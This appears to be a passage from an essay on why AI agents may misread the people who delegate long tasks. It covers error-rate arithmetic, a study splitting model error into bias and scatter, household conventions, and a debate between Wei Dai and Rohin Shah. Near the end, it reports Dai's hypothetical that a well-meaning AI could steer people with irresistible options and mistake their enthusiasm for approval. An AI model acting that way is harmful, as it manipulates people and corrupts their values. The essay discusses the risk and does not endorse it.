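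This makes early questions more valuable. At a 0.5% chance of error, a question that takes the manager two minutes is worth asking only if a mistake would waste more than 400 minutes. Choosing the wrong font won't waste that much time, but writing a long report for the wrong readers easily could. A good agent would therefore guess the font but ask who the readers are before it starts.

The value of *q* may also change during a job. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, at least in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 could reason, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. The experimenters gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the mistakes were failures to carry out the task, not misreadings. But Laban and colleagues found that the models they tested similarly built on their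 own wrong assumptions about the user.

The number of decisions left to the agent could even grow faster than the length of the task. Someone who delegates an hour's work has usually decided what it is for, but someone who delegates a month's work may also leave the agent to decide which parts are worth doing, when to change course and when to stop.

### Scattered and consistent errors

A model that fails a long task may make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, measured how much of models' error is of each kind.

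They divide error into squared bias, which measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is 3 too high, which gives a squared bias of 9, and its variance is 1. Its total error is 10, and its error-incoherence is 10%. A second model answers 7 or 13 equally often. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 9. Its total error is 9, slightly lower than the first model's, but its error-incoherence is 100%.

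In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Models generally attempted each task at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the researchers compared which automatic tests each attempt passed.

The longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from scatter. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could have explained this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

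Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions, and improved fastest on the hardest ones. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

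Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their study is not evidence that more capable models misread people more often on hard tasks, because it measures scatter in errors, and the tasks behind these figures had well-defined right answers. A model that gets the same chemistry question wrong 30 times has a high bias, but it hasn't misread what anyone wanted. The researchers write in their summary that they measure "what do errors look like, rather than how frequently they occur".

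If misreadings on long tasks vary in the same way from one attempt to the next, comparing several attempts would expose more of them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, but bias didn't change. Averaging therefore wouldn't remove a consistent misreading. It also works better for questions than for actions, since an agent can't send ten versions of an email and average them.

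### Private conventions

Even a two-minute job can be unfamiliar. An agent that handles someone's email and shopping might be asked to "get the usual for Sunday" or "tell Sam we're running late". The family knows that the usual is a roast chicken, except when a vegetarian cousin visits, and that there are two Sams. None of this was in the model's training data, so even a more capable model could not have learned it there.

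Longer tasks involve more decisions, and each decision is harder when it is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent misreads 0.5% of familiar decisions and 5% of unfamiliar ones. A task with 100 familiar decisions has a 39% chance of at least one misreading. If 10 of those decisions are unfamiliar instead, the chance rises to 62%, and those 10 account for more than half of the expected misreadings.

People who think better models misread less can reply that general knowledge of people still applies in unfamiliar settings. A new housekeeper doesn't need to be told that a birthday present should arrive before the birthday, or that an email about a funeral calls for a different tone from one about a football match. Only a small part of what the housekeeper needs to know is specific to the household, and much of that is in old messages and receipts. A capable agent could search these and notice that two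 people are named Sam.

Experiments partly support this reply. Opus 4.5 nearly always coped when Pu and colleagues removed background from requests. Their definition of background includes business logic and implicit requirements, which sounds close to private conventions. But they built the requests from existing benchmarks, where general knowledge may supply much of what is missing. Opus 4.5's success is therefore weak evidence that it could guess what a particular family means by "the usual".

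In *IntentGrasp*, a small model could only partly apply what it learned in training to subjects the training left out. Those subjects were public, and the learning might transfer less well to something private, like a household's habits.

Other skills transfer very unevenly. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception, so this is evidence about skill rather than about reading intentions. Still, a model's success with software is a poor guide to how it will handle someone's online shopping.

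Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to working for a particular person. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers considered none of the results useful. But the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. To succeed, a model needs both scientific judgment and an understanding of what METR's researchers want, and the scores don't separate the two.

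There is reason to expect models to improve faster at long tasks than at understanding the people who assign them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Models are easy to train in those two fields because a computer can check their answers. A computer can't check whether an agent told the right Sam unless it is given the one the family meant. If the length of the jobs models can do grows faster than their understanding of people improves, *N* will grow faster than *q* falls.

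Unfamiliarity may wear off, however. An agent that keeps notes needs to learn about the vegetarian cousin only once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score each task separately, so they can't show whether doing one task helped with the next. A useful study would follow people who delegate a new kind of work, such as managing their email, and compare how often the agent misreads them in the first month and the sixth. It would also need to record which decisions they had stopped delegating, since people may take back the work that went badly.

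### New situations and unsettled views

Sometimes the task is also new to the person delegating it. Someone who has never had an assistant has never had to decide whether one may turn down a wedding invitation in her name. She hasn't formed a preference, so searching her old emails won't reveal one.

Wei Dai worries about a much larger version of this problem, in which well-meaning AI could corrupt human values. In the discussion of Christiano's post, he quoted his own essay on this, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are any different. People formed their values in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and an AI could put them in situations so new that "their value systems no longer give sensible answers". An AI trying to improve the world might also find options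 that people can't resist, such as a more powerful version of video game addiction, and mistake their enthusiasm for approval.

Rohin Shah replied that a capable system could easily learn from history that power corrupts people and that humanity has disliked the results. It could also learn that many people resent being manipulated through their own desires. That should at least make the system less confident about giving anyone sudden power or an irresistible new game.

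Shah conceded that some future events may have no precedent to learn from, and that he didn't know how to deal with those. Dai thought that even learning from the precedents would be hard, because a system trained to recognise which past changes people regretted would itself face situations unlike its training data.

Neither of them offered evidence about how often this would happen, and today's agents mostly do work that people already understand. As agents take on newer kinds of work, it may become harder to say what counts as a misreading. If an agent turns down the wedding invitation and its owner is pleased at first but regrets it a year later, whether the agent misread her depends on when someone asks her.
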